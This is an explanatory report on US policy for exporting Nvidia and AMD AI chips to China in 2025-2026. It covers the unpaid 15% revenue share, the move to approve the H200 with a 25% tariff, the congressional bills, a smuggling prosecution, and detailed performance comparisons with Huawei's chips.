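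Su told investors not to read the sales as a sign of wider demand. AMD forecast about $100 million of revenue from China for the first quarter of 2026 and assumed nothing beyond that.

### The expected share and the actual sales

One estimate in August 2025 was that Nvidia would sell 1.5 million H20s for $23 billion. That was an optimistic figure but not an absurd one, equal to about ten months of sales at the rate before the ban. The government's share would have been:

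15% × $23 billion = $3.45 billion

The same calculation on the sales Nvidia reported under the licences gives:

15% × $60 million = $9 million

Nvidia's share would therefore have been about 0.25% of the expected amount. The August estimate implies a price of roughly $15,300 a chip. At that price, $60 million would buy about 3,900 H20s instead of 1.5 million.

For AMD, 15% of $390 million is $58.5 million, and the forecast for early 2026 would add $15 million if AMD met it. So most of the money the arrangement could have raised was due from AMD, the smaller company.

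| Company and period | Sales to China | 15% of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, quarter to October 26, 2025 | About $50 million | $7.5 million |
| Nvidia H20, later sales under the August licences | About $10 million (implied) | $1.5 million |
| AMD MI308, October to December 2025 | About $390 million | $58.5 million |
| **Total** | **About $450 million** | **$67.5 million** |

Even this total is under 2% of $3.45 billion, and the government would have received it only if both companies had paid in full.

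### Whether anyone paid

Nvidia appears to have refused to pay. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that he had opposed the 15% share and had told the administration that Nvidia would not pay it, because he saw no legal basis for it. *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (News Made Clear, 2026) attributes this account to the news channel MS NOW. Representative Gregory Meeks, a senior House Democrat, had already described Teter's testimony in similar terms, according to *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026).

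Both are secondhand accounts, but they fit the cautious wording Nvidia used with investors in August 2025. Its annual report kept that wording, except that the share officials expected had become "15% or more". News coverage often followed Trump's version instead. As late as December 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) described both companies as having agreed to share the revenue.

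It is less clear whether AMD paid. CEO Lisa Su said in December 2025 that the company was ready to pay 15% on MI308 shipments to China, Reuters reported. AMD then recorded $390 million of those sales, but there is no public record of a payment to the government.

That silence is weaker evidence of nonpayment for AMD than for Nvidia. A company as large as AMD could include a $58.5 million payment in its costs without listing it separately, and the government never published a procedure from which outsiders could learn where to look for the money. AMD may have paid without either side announcing it. It may also have waited for a formal demand that the administration, which by then had turned to the H200 and a different way of charging for it, never sent.

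## How did Washington move from the H20 to the H200 by December 2025?

On August 11, 2025, the day he confirmed the 15% deal, President Trump told reporters that he might let Nvidia sell China a weakened version of its newest chip. His senior advisers opposed the idea, and he dropped it in the autumn. By late November officials were instead discussing the H200, an older chip that Nvidia had not weakened, and on December 8 Trump announced that he would allow its sale to China.

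### The reduced Blackwell chip

The H20 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. Trump described "a somewhat enhanced-in-a-negative-way Blackwell" with 30% to 50% taken off, apparently from its computing power, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump opens door to sales of version of Nvidia’s next-gen AI chips* (2025). He expected Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to visit him again about it.

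Saif Khan, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, replied that China could buy enough scaled-down chips to build "world-leading, frontier-scale AI supercomputers". The arithmetic supports him, because a buyer of half-speed chips needs about twice as many for the same work, plus the electricity and networking to run them. That costs more, but it is much easier than making up for the low speed of the H20, which is about a seventh as fast as the H100.

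Huang said on August 22 that Nvidia was discussing a new chip for China with the administration and that the decision was up to the US government (Kurtenbach, 2025, *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’*). News outlets called the chip the B30A.

It was unclear who in the government would weigh such a request. In September, The Wire China (2025) reported that the administration had gutted the National Security Council, which used to drive export control policy, and that some officials thought this had left China technology policy "at the whim of the president". One former official compared it to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". Most of these sources spoke anonymously, and some had lost influence or jobs in the change, so they may have exaggerated. In October, Trump's advisers seem to have talked him out of something he was inclined to do, which doesn't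 fit their description very well.

### The meeting in South Korea

Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Busan on October 30. The day before, he had called the Blackwell chip "super-duper" and said he might raise it with Xi. After the meeting he told reporters on Air Force One, "We're not talking about the Blackwell", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025). He said that he and Xi had discussed semiconductors, that China would talk to Nvidia about taking chips, and that the United States was "sort of the arbitrator or the referee". Xinhua's account of the meeting did not mention chips.

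Washington was more than a "referee". Nvidia needed a US licence to ship a Blackwell chip with the performance Trump had described, so his administration would have had to decide whether to allow any sale Nvidia agreed with Chinese buyers.

Four days later, *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal that Trump had wanted to discuss a request from Huang to allow Blackwell sales. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others told him that the sales would threaten national security by strengthening China's AI data centres. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also opposed the sales, and Trump did not raise the subject. The Journal's sources were current and former officials, some of whom may have opposed the sales themselves and had a reason to present the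 outcome as a victory, but their account is consistent with Trump's public remarks on October 29 and 30.

Lutnick's opposition is consistent with his defense of the H20 in July, which rested partly on the argument that it was only the fourth-best chip the United States could sell. He could not have said the same of a Blackwell, even a reduced one.

Trump's advisers had kept one product out of the bargaining in Busan, but he agreed to ease other technology controls. He suspended for a year a rule that had restricted more Chinese companies' access to advanced technology, and China halted its most sweeping export curbs on critical minerals, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia Wins Approval to Sell H200 Chips to China*.

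That same week Huang said Nvidia had not applied for licences to sell its newest chips in China, because the Chinese had "made it very clear that they don't want Nvidia to be there right now". This can be consistent with the Journal's report of a request, since asking the president to change a policy is different from applying for a licence for a particular sale, and there was little point in applying while the bureau's presumption of denial stood. Huang's remark left open whether China would take a better chip than the H20. One person familiar with discussions in the Chinese market told Reuters that they would still consider the B30A if Washington approved it.

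### From the B30A to the H200

In early November the White House told other agencies that it would not allow sales of the B30A to China, according to three people cited in Liu's *U.S. to Block Nvidia’s Sale of Scaled-Back AI Chips to China* in The Information. Customers could train large language models on the B30A if they linked enough of the chips efficiently, and Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Profit's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips* adds that Nvidia was modifying the design, hoping the administration would reconsider.

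Nvidia told Reuters only that it had "zero share" of the Chinese data-centre market and left China out of its forecasts. A spokesperson told The Wire China that "there is no product called B30A planned, designed, or produced" and that degraded chips could not succeed in China. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the report of samples, unless they went by another name. The second is easier to believe after what had happened to the H20, and it also helped Nvidia by giving it a reason to ask for permission to sell full-strength chips.

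On November 21, about two weeks after the White House ruled out the B30A, Bloomberg's *Trump Team Floats Idea of Selling Nvidia H200 Chips to China* (2025) reported that Trump's team had "in recent days" discussed selling the H200 to China but had made no final decision and might never act on the idea. Reuters' sources said the same day that the Commerce Department was reviewing its policy of barring such sales and that warmer relations between the United States and China had improved the prospects for them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. mulls letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, sources say* (2025).

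Three days later, Lutnick confirmed that Trump was weighing the sale of advanced Nvidia chips and would decide himself. In an interview reported in Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025), Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and understood Xi "the best". Lutnick's reason is notable because knowing Xi well helps in a negotiation but has little to do with judging what a chip can do.

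Huang met Trump on December 3 and discussed export controls with him. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Unsure Whether China Would Accept H200 Chips* (2025) reported that Huang, when asked afterwards, was unsure whether Beijing would let companies buy the H200. Lutnick later told CNBC that Trump and Huang had talked about the sale "more than a dozen times". According to Gill's *Nvidia CEO Reportedly Spoke To Trump* (2025), Huang mainly argued that Chinese developers who grew used to Chinese technology would gain expertise that could eventually challenge American leadership. Officials had made a similar argument for the H20.

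### Why officials settled on the H200

There are two accounts of the reasoning, both from unnamed sources. In the first, Washington turned to the H200 because the H20 had failed in China. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, reported for the news site Semafor that some in the White House saw China's rejection of the H20 as a win for Chinese chipmakers and "went back to the drawing board", hoping the H200 was powerful enough for Beijing to let it in.

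In the second account, Trump concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems of comparable performance, a person familiar with the deliberations said in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials had considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to exporting all of them to flood the Chinese market and overwhelm Huawei.

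Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* adds, citing Bloomberg, that officials had looked at Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips that competes with Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system. They also concluded that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026, although other reports put its planned output at 600,000.

The Huawei argument depends a good deal on both of these judgements. In that comparison, Huawei needs more than five of its chips for each Nvidia chip, so a CloudMatrix can match an Nvidia system even though each of its chips is much slower. China gains little from H200s if Huawei can make enough 910Cs to fill all the data centres Chinese companies want to build. If it can make only 600,000, enough for about 1,560 CloudMatrix systems, imported H200s add to a limited supply. The administration published no basis for its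 estimate, which was at least three times the reported plan.

The two accounts are compatible, but one is more awkward for the administration. If Chinese buyers could already get comparable systems in quantity, it is harder to see why they would want the H200 enough for its sale to hold back Huawei. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, more simply, that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between sending Blackwells, which Trump had declined to do, and sending nothing, which they thought would help Huawei.

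How much of a compromise the H200 was depends on the use. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the Blackwell chips in use at American AI companies were about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training and five times as fast for inference, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). A Blackwell chip slowed by 30% to 50% would therefore have 0.75 to 1.05 times the H200's training speed and 2.5 to 3.5 times its inference speed. This is rough, since a real design could cut computing power and leave memory alone. But it suggests that for training, the use that worried critics of the B30A, the H200 gave China about as much as the reduced Blackwell would have. The advisers had kept back mainly inference speed and the newest design.

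### Congress and the GAIN AI Act

While Trump was deciding, members of both parties in Congress were trying to limit what he could approve. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it in September as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it can carry measures that might not get a vote on their own.

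The text, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), applied to licence applications for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and to certain countries that host their military or intelligence facilities. A seller would first have had to announce the price and quantity of the proposed sale, give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips on the same terms, and give those buyers preference. It would then have had to certify that:

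- no American requests for the same or a comparable chip were waiting;
- it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog or taking production capacity away from American orders;
- it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms.

The Commerce Department would have had to refuse any application without the certificate.

None of this banned sales to China. The bill's opening statement said the department should deny licences for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, but it was only a "sense of Congress", which isn't binding. Even so, the certificate might have stopped most exports because, according to the same statement, American buyers were already waiting many months for the latest chips.

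Nvidia said the bill was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers, and that the bill would restrict global competition. If Nvidia was right about its American customers, the certificate would have delayed each sale by about three weeks and required the company to disclose some prices. It would have been harder for Nvidia to vouch that an export would not lead to a shortage, because demand was growing quickly and the company would have faced penalties for misrepresentation.

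The White House took Nvidia's side. By late September David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was urging Senate Republicans to drop the measure because the administration was concerned that it would undermine the plan to flood world markets with American chips and conflict with recent deals on sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The senators instead put it in a package of amendments regarded as noncontroversial and passed the defence bill in October, as Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported. Warren said Americans should not have to "wait in line behind China's tech giants".

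The House version of the defence bill had no such provision, so the outcome depended on negotiations between the two chambers. Industry was split, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft, Amazon and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed the measure, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. Microsoft and Amazon buy Nvidia's chips in huge numbers, and the bill would have given them priority access to its output.

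Huang also spoke to reporters on December 3, the day he saw Trump. Outside the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, he said he had come to Washington to "answer questions about AI". The negotiators left the measure out, and Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called this a major win for the company. Nvidia's lobbying surely helped, but the White House was lobbying for the same result and the House had not included the measure in the first place, so it is hard to say how much the company achieved by itself. The Senate approved the final defence bill on December 17, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

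### The SAFE Chips Act

On December 4, with the GAIN AI Act failing and the H200 under discussion, three Republican senators (Pete Ricketts, Tom Cotton and David McCormick) and three Democrats (Chris Coons, Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim) introduced a stricter bill, the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act. It would have required the Commerce Department to deny every application to export an advanced data-centre chip to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there. The department could not have changed the technical limits for 30 months. After that, each change would have required a majority vote of the government's End-User Review Committee and a briefing to Congress 30 days in advance.

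Ricketts' office said the bill would write the administration's own current limits into law, in Office of Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). The numbers in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) support that description, because the H20 falls below every one of them, and only just below several. It would have met the GAIN AI Act's definition easily, on memory bandwidth alone. Under either bill, a chip counted as advanced if it reached any one of these limits:

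| Measure | H20 | GAIN AI Act limit | SAFE Chips Act limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, whatever the density | 2,368 | None | 4,800 |
| TPP, if performance density is at least 1.6 | 2,368 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Performance density, if TPP is at least 1,600 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 1,400 | 4,100 |
| Interconnect bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 900 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
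| Memory and interconnect bandwidth combined | 4,900 | 1,700 | 5,000 |

The sponsors had therefore accepted the H20 sales that many in Congress had attacked in the summer, and tried to stop the administration from approving more powerful chips. Their proposal would have blocked sales of the H200, whose TPP is far above 4,800, until at least mid-2028.

The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and Digital Policy Alert's *Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act* records no step after its introduction. Trump announced the H200 decision four days after the bill was introduced. On December 19, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed another approach in the AI Overwatch Act. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that Mast's bill would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries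 if the chips are at least as capable as the H20, much as it does with arms sales.

### The post of December 8

Trump (2025) announced the decision on his social network, Truth Social, at 4:29 p.m. Washington time on Monday, December 8. The post, about 150 words long, was the main public statement of the policy for the next five weeks.

Trump wrote in his post that Nvidia could ship H200s to "approved customers in China, and other Countries", but did not say who would approve them or how. Nvidia's statement that evening was more specific on both points, referring to "approved commercial customers, vetted by the Department of Commerce". The mention of other countries was odd, since the 2023 rules already favoured approval for most countries outside the arms-embargo group. Trump may have meant other embargoed countries, or just that sales elsewhere would continue.

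Exports would take place "under conditions that allow for continued strong National Security", but the post did not list those conditions. It did not limit the number of chips or rule out any type of buyer, such as the Chinese military or companies that work for it.

Trump wrote in his post that he had "informed" Xi, who had "responded positively". Free Malaysia Today's *Trump says US will allow sale of Nvidia AI chips to China* (2025) said Trump had announced an agreement with Xi, but the post did not claim one. Asked about the decision, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said only that the two countries should achieve "mutual benefits through cooperation". Chinese officials were meanwhile asking large technology companies how many H200s they wanted. The Financial Times reported that Beijing still planned to limit access, so Xi's reported response did not guarantee that customs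 officers would let the chips in.

Trump wrote in the post that "$25% will be paid to the United States of America". Reuters reported that the White House did not immediately explain the figure, but an official later confirmed that Trump meant 25%.

Trump then blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "'degraded' products that nobody wanted" and declared that era over. But customers had bought $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when his own administration stopped the sales. His criticism fits the months after August better, when the Chinese government was discouraging purchases, but by then his administration was licensing the chip. He had also proposed in August to cut a Blackwell's performance by up to half. In the post, he didn't withdraw the H20 licences or say what would happen to the 15% share.

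The newest chips stayed off limits. Trump said American customers were "already moving forward" with Blackwell chips and would soon have their successor, Rubin, and that neither was "part of this deal". Because he set the limit by product name, it was unclear how China's access would change as the newest generation aged. He didn't say whether China could buy chips one generation behind, which would make Blackwell eligible once Rubin was widely available, or only chips up to a fixed level of performance, which would keep Blackwell off limits.

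According to the post, the Commerce Department was "finalizing the details", and the same approach would apply to "AMD, Intel, and other GREAT American Companies". The post named none of their chips and gave no technical limit, so these companies could only guess which of their products matched the H200.

### Who would pay the 25%, and on what

In his sentence about the money, Trump did not specify who would pay or what the percentage would apply to. Press reports used different terms, including "fee", "surcharge" and "cut", which can mean quite different things. Suppose Nvidia would charge $100 for a chip. If the government takes a 25% cut of revenue, the customer pays $100, of which the government gets $25 and Nvidia keeps $75. With a 25% surcharge, the customer pays $125 and Nvidia keeps the full $100.

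A White House official told Reuters that the government would collect the money as an import tax when the chips entered the United States from Taiwan, where they are made. American officials would review the chips for security in the United States before they went on to China. This adds a third possibility, because importers normally pay duty on the declared value of goods when they arrive. If the declared value was $80, the duty would be $20, whatever the chip later sold for in China. Whether Nvidia or its customer bore the cost would then depend on the price they agreed on.

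Routing the chips through the United States also had a legal purpose. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Asianet Newsable, that officials were looking for a structure that would not look like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China would never enter the United States, so there would be no import to tax. The security review gave officials another reason for the route, though it was unclear what they could learn from inspecting a standard Nvidia product.

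Administration officials said the approvals were not final and could change depending on the volumes and the list of recipients, Barchart reported. On January 14, 2026, the government settled the method of payment by imposing a 25% tariff that Nvidia would have to pay before selling the chips in China, according to Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026).

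### The smuggling case announced the same day

Also on December 8, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. In newly unsealed court documents, prosecutors said Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty on October 10 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China.

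Prosecutors also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, whose cases had not been tried. Prosecutors alleged that conspirators had bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be supplying American customers or buyers in countries where no licence was needed. Workers in US warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the chips for export as generic computer parts. Investigators seized more than $50 million worth of chips.

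The attempted trade was worth more than two and a half times the $60 million of H20s that Nvidia sold under its August licences. This is some evidence that Chinese buyers wanted the stronger chips badly enough to take legal risks, although the smuggling mostly happened before the April 2025 ban, when they could still buy H20s freely.

Exporting the H100 and H200 to China required a licence, with a presumption of denial. The department described such exports as "strictly prohibited", which slightly overstated the rules but made little difference in practice. Anyone who shipped the chips without a licence, as Hsu did, committed a crime.

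Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority" and said they were integral to modern military applications. Within hours, Trump approved sales of one of them, the H200. The two positions are compatible if licensing lets the government know who gets the chips and control what happens to them, since it doesn't know who a smuggler's customers are. But licensing doesn't change what the chips can do, which was Ganjei's main concern.

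Trump's post did not change the law. The Commerce Department had not yet revised its licensing policy, so on December 9 it was still illegal under export rules to ship an H200 to China without a licence.

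## How much more powerful is the H200 than the H20?

The H200 does about 6.7 times as many calculations per second as the H20 but reads its memory only 1.2 times as fast, so its advantage is very large for training and can be small for inference. Analysts estimated in early 2026 that the largest permitted sales would give China at least twice as much computing power as its own chipmakers could produce that year. Later evidence on Huawei's production suggests that the two amounts would be about equal.

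### The chips side by side

| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations per second, trillions | TPP | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 141 | 4.8 |
| AMD MI325X | 2024 | 2,615 | 20,919 | 256 | 6.0 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2025 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 2025 | About 1,560 | About 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
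| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 1,000 | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 |

For the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half the multiplications because developers have set the weights involved to zero. Lenovo Press, which publishes guides to Lenovo's servers, lists the speed without sparsity as 1,979 trillion. The export rules use this lower number to calculate total processing performance (TPP), the measure that multiplies speed by bit length:

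1,979 × 8 = 15,832

15,832 ÷ 2,368 = 6.7

AMD also publishes both speeds for the MI325X, and the table uses the lower one. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) gives speed and bandwidth for a server with eight B300s, so the table divides those figures by eight. The B300's TPP is higher than 4,500 × 8 because the chip processes 4-bit numbers at three times its 8-bit speed, and the rules count whichever score is higher.

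The 950DT figures come from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by Huawei executive Xu (2025). He also said that a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs delivers up to 300,000 trillion operations per second. That is 781 trillion per chip, presumably on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 12,500. The 910C's memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

Published comparisons of the H200 and H20 differ slightly. The Institute for Progress put the H200 at "almost 6x" the H20, although the speeds in its report give a ratio of 6.7. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, put it at more than six times.

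Comparisons with the old export limits vary more because there were two limits. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the main limit of 4,800 but almost ten times the 1,600 used in the density test. The Institute for Progress probably used the second limit for its figure of "almost 10x".

### Why the two ratios differ

The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth, largely because of what the 2023 rules measured. To meet the rules, Nvidia had to cut the H20's arithmetic speed but not its memory bandwidth. The H200 uses the same silicon die at full speed, with somewhat newer memory.

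Arithmetic speed is usually the bottleneck in training. A run that takes 30 days on H200s would take about 200 days on the same number of H20s, assuming both kept their arithmetic units equally busy. That could make the H20 impractical for a company trying to keep up with competitors that release new models every few months.

For inference, the H200's advantage depends on how many users the chip serves at once. With the same model of 70 billion 8-bit weights and a single user, an H20 can read all the weights about 57 times a second and an H200 about 69 times, so the H200 is only 20% faster. If the operator serves several users in one pass, each user adds more arithmetic, but the chip still reads the weights only once. The H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users and the H200 at about 206. Between those two points, the H200 goes from 1.2 times as fast as the H20 to 6.7 times as fast.

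That calculation leaves out the memory each user needs for a record of the conversation so far. Once the weights are loaded, the H20 has 26 gigabytes left for these records and the H200 has 71, so the H200 can serve more people at once. The Institute for Progress notes that the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but better memory, and that by Nvidia's figures it can reach up to twice the H100's inference performance. But the chip also has to read each user's record for every new token. In long conversations, this reading takes up more of the time and reduces the H200's advantage over the H20 towards a factor of 1.2.

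The H200's advantage also depends on the type of work. Before a model starts writing, it processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. The chip uses each weight for many tokens during prefill, so arithmetic speed limits performance, as in training. A service that reads long documents and writes short summaries would gain much more from the H200 than one that writes long answers to short questions.

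### How many H20s would replace 100,000 H200s?

The answer depends on which measure the buyer needs to match:

By computing power: 100,000 × 15,832 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 670,000 H20s

By memory bandwidth: 100,000 × 4.8 ÷ 4.0 = 120,000 H20s

Which chip is cheaper depends on whether a buyer needs computing power or memory bandwidth. The Institute for Progress used a price of $11,500 for an H20. Its later report, *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), cited a reported price of $27,000 for H200s offered to Chinese customers. At those prices, 100,000 H200s would cost $2.7 billion. Matching their computing power with H20s would cost about $7.7 billion, but matching their memory bandwidth would cost only about $1.4 billion.

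The institute also estimated that Nvidia had made about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. Together, they have the computing power of about 218,000 H200s.

These calculations leave out networking. Chips training one model have to exchange results constantly, and 670,000 of them need far more cables and switches than 100,000. They also spend more time waiting for one another's results, so matching the speed of 100,000 H200s would probably take more than 670,000 H20s. The larger group would also need more electricity and buildings and have more breakdowns, which the calculations don't include. Matching the H200s' total memory rather than their speed would take about 147,000 H20s. Software makes little difference here because both chips run Nvidia's, but it matters a great deal in comparisons with Huawei's chips.

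### How far behind Blackwell is the H200?

A B300 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H200. Reuters reported the Institute for Progress estimate of 1.5 times for training as a difference in speed, but the figure in the institute's report is a comparison of costs. The reduced Blackwell chip that President Trump suggested in August 2025 would have been 1.1 to 1.6 times as fast as one H200. The White House therefore held back some training speed, but not much, when it chose the H200 over the reduced Blackwell.

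In the cost estimate, much of the extra expense of using H200s instead of B300s comes from networking. If a group of B300s costs $100 million, $71 million goes on servers, $19 million on the network between them and $10 million on energy. Matching it takes 2.25 times as many H200s. Each H200 is cheaper, so the servers cost about $87 million, but the network grows with the number of chips and costs $43 million. Energy costs $15 million. The total is about $145 million, which the institute rounds to 50% extra.

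Nvidia advertises a much bigger lead for Blackwell, at 30 times the H200's inference performance. The Institute for Progress divided this by 2 because few companies could yet make full use of 4-bit arithmetic, by 3.5 because H200s could in principle work in larger linked groups, and by 2.5 to account for price. That left Blackwell with a 1.7-fold advantage.

The networking adjustment is the weakest of the three. It relies on linking more than eight H200s with Nvidia's fastest connections, and Nvidia no longer appears to sell a system that does this. Industry experts told the institute that without such links, Blackwell would be 2.5 to 5 times as cost-effective as the H200 for typical large models.

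### How does the H200 compare with Huawei's chips?

The H200 has about 27% more computing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, which was Huawei's best chip when Trump announced his decision. The difference in practice is probably larger. McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek found the 910C performed 60% as well as Nvidia's H100, which has the same computing power as the H200. Some of the shortfall may come from Huawei's software. According to the research organization Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

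Huawei's 910C has over five times the computing power of Nvidia's H20, but the H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth. Both sides therefore had a point when officials and members of Congress argued over the two companies' chips in the summer of 2025.

Huawei's newer 950DT has less computing power than the 910C and about half as much as the H200. Epoch AI attributes the drop from the 910C mainly to manufacturing. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 series depends much more on SMIC, a less advanced Chinese manufacturer. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect, so Huawei can get more working chips out of SMIC's factories. However, the 950DT has faster memory than the 910C and supports the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats that AI developers increasingly use.

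Huawei's products do not always match its plans. It said the 950PR, a sister chip designed for prefill, would perform 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second and have 128 gigabytes of memory. The version in its Atlas 350 card performs 1,560 trillion and has 112 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The 950DT has at least reached customers. The first computing centre to use it opened in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

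In late 2025, McGuire and the Institute for Progress both expected, based on Huawei's published plans for the Ascend 960, that Huawei would not match the H200 until the last quarter of 2027. The 960's planned TPP of 16,000 is slightly higher than the H200's. Huawei has since moved the launch of the first version, the 960DT, up to the first quarter of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If Huawei keeps to that date, the H200's lead over Huawei's best chip will end about nine months earlier than they expected, though Huawei would still have to make the new chip in large numbers.

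### How much computing power would H200 sales add?

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the main issue was whether the United States sold China a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million.

McGuire's December 2025 estimate assumed sales of 3 million H200s in 2026. To avoid exaggerating their effect, he used a high estimate of Huawei's output, 2 million chips split equally between the 910C and the 950 series. By the specifications above, those chips would have as much computing power as about 1.3 million H200s. In CFR's *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, he wrote that the sales would "at least triple" the computing power China could add that year, and his assumptions give a total about 3.3 times as large. He concluded that the sales would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

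The January 2026 rule set a much lower ceiling, limiting sales of each chip to China to half the number sold for use in the United States. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, started from an estimate that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s and assumed that 85% had gone to American customers. Half of the American sales, plus a small number of AMD chips, would equal 890,000 H200s. For Chinese output, the paper averaged two forecasts, one of 300,000 Ascend 910Cs and the other of 600,000 plus 100,000 of a planned successor, to get the equivalent of 390,000 H200s. Sales at the ceiling would therefore add more than twice China's own production.

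In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire estimated that 1 million H200s would increase the computing power China installed in 2026 by 250%. That implies domestic output equal to 400,000 H200s, less than a third of the high case he used a month earlier. In March, the Institute for Progress put the ceiling at 817,000 to 1 million chips, or about four times what China could make. These estimates are only partly independent because both CNAS and the institute took their sales figures from Epoch AI.

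### Did China make as few chips as they assumed?

Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is much higher, at 1.5 million chips, made up of 750,000 of the 950PR, 430,000 of the 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT. Together they have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, or the same number of H200s. The estimate comes from a model based largely on memory supplies, not a count, but it matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

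| Estimate | H200s or equivalent sold | Chinese output assumed, in H200s | Sales as a share of that output | Sales as a share of Epoch AI's 880,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, December 2025 | 3 million | About 1.3 million | About 230% | About 340% |
| McGuire, January 2026 | 1 million | 400,000 (implied) | 250% | About 114% |
| CNAS, January 2026 | 890,000 | 390,000 | About 230% | About 101% |
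| Institute for Progress, March 2026 | Up to 1 million | About 250,000 (implied) | About 400% | Up to 114% |

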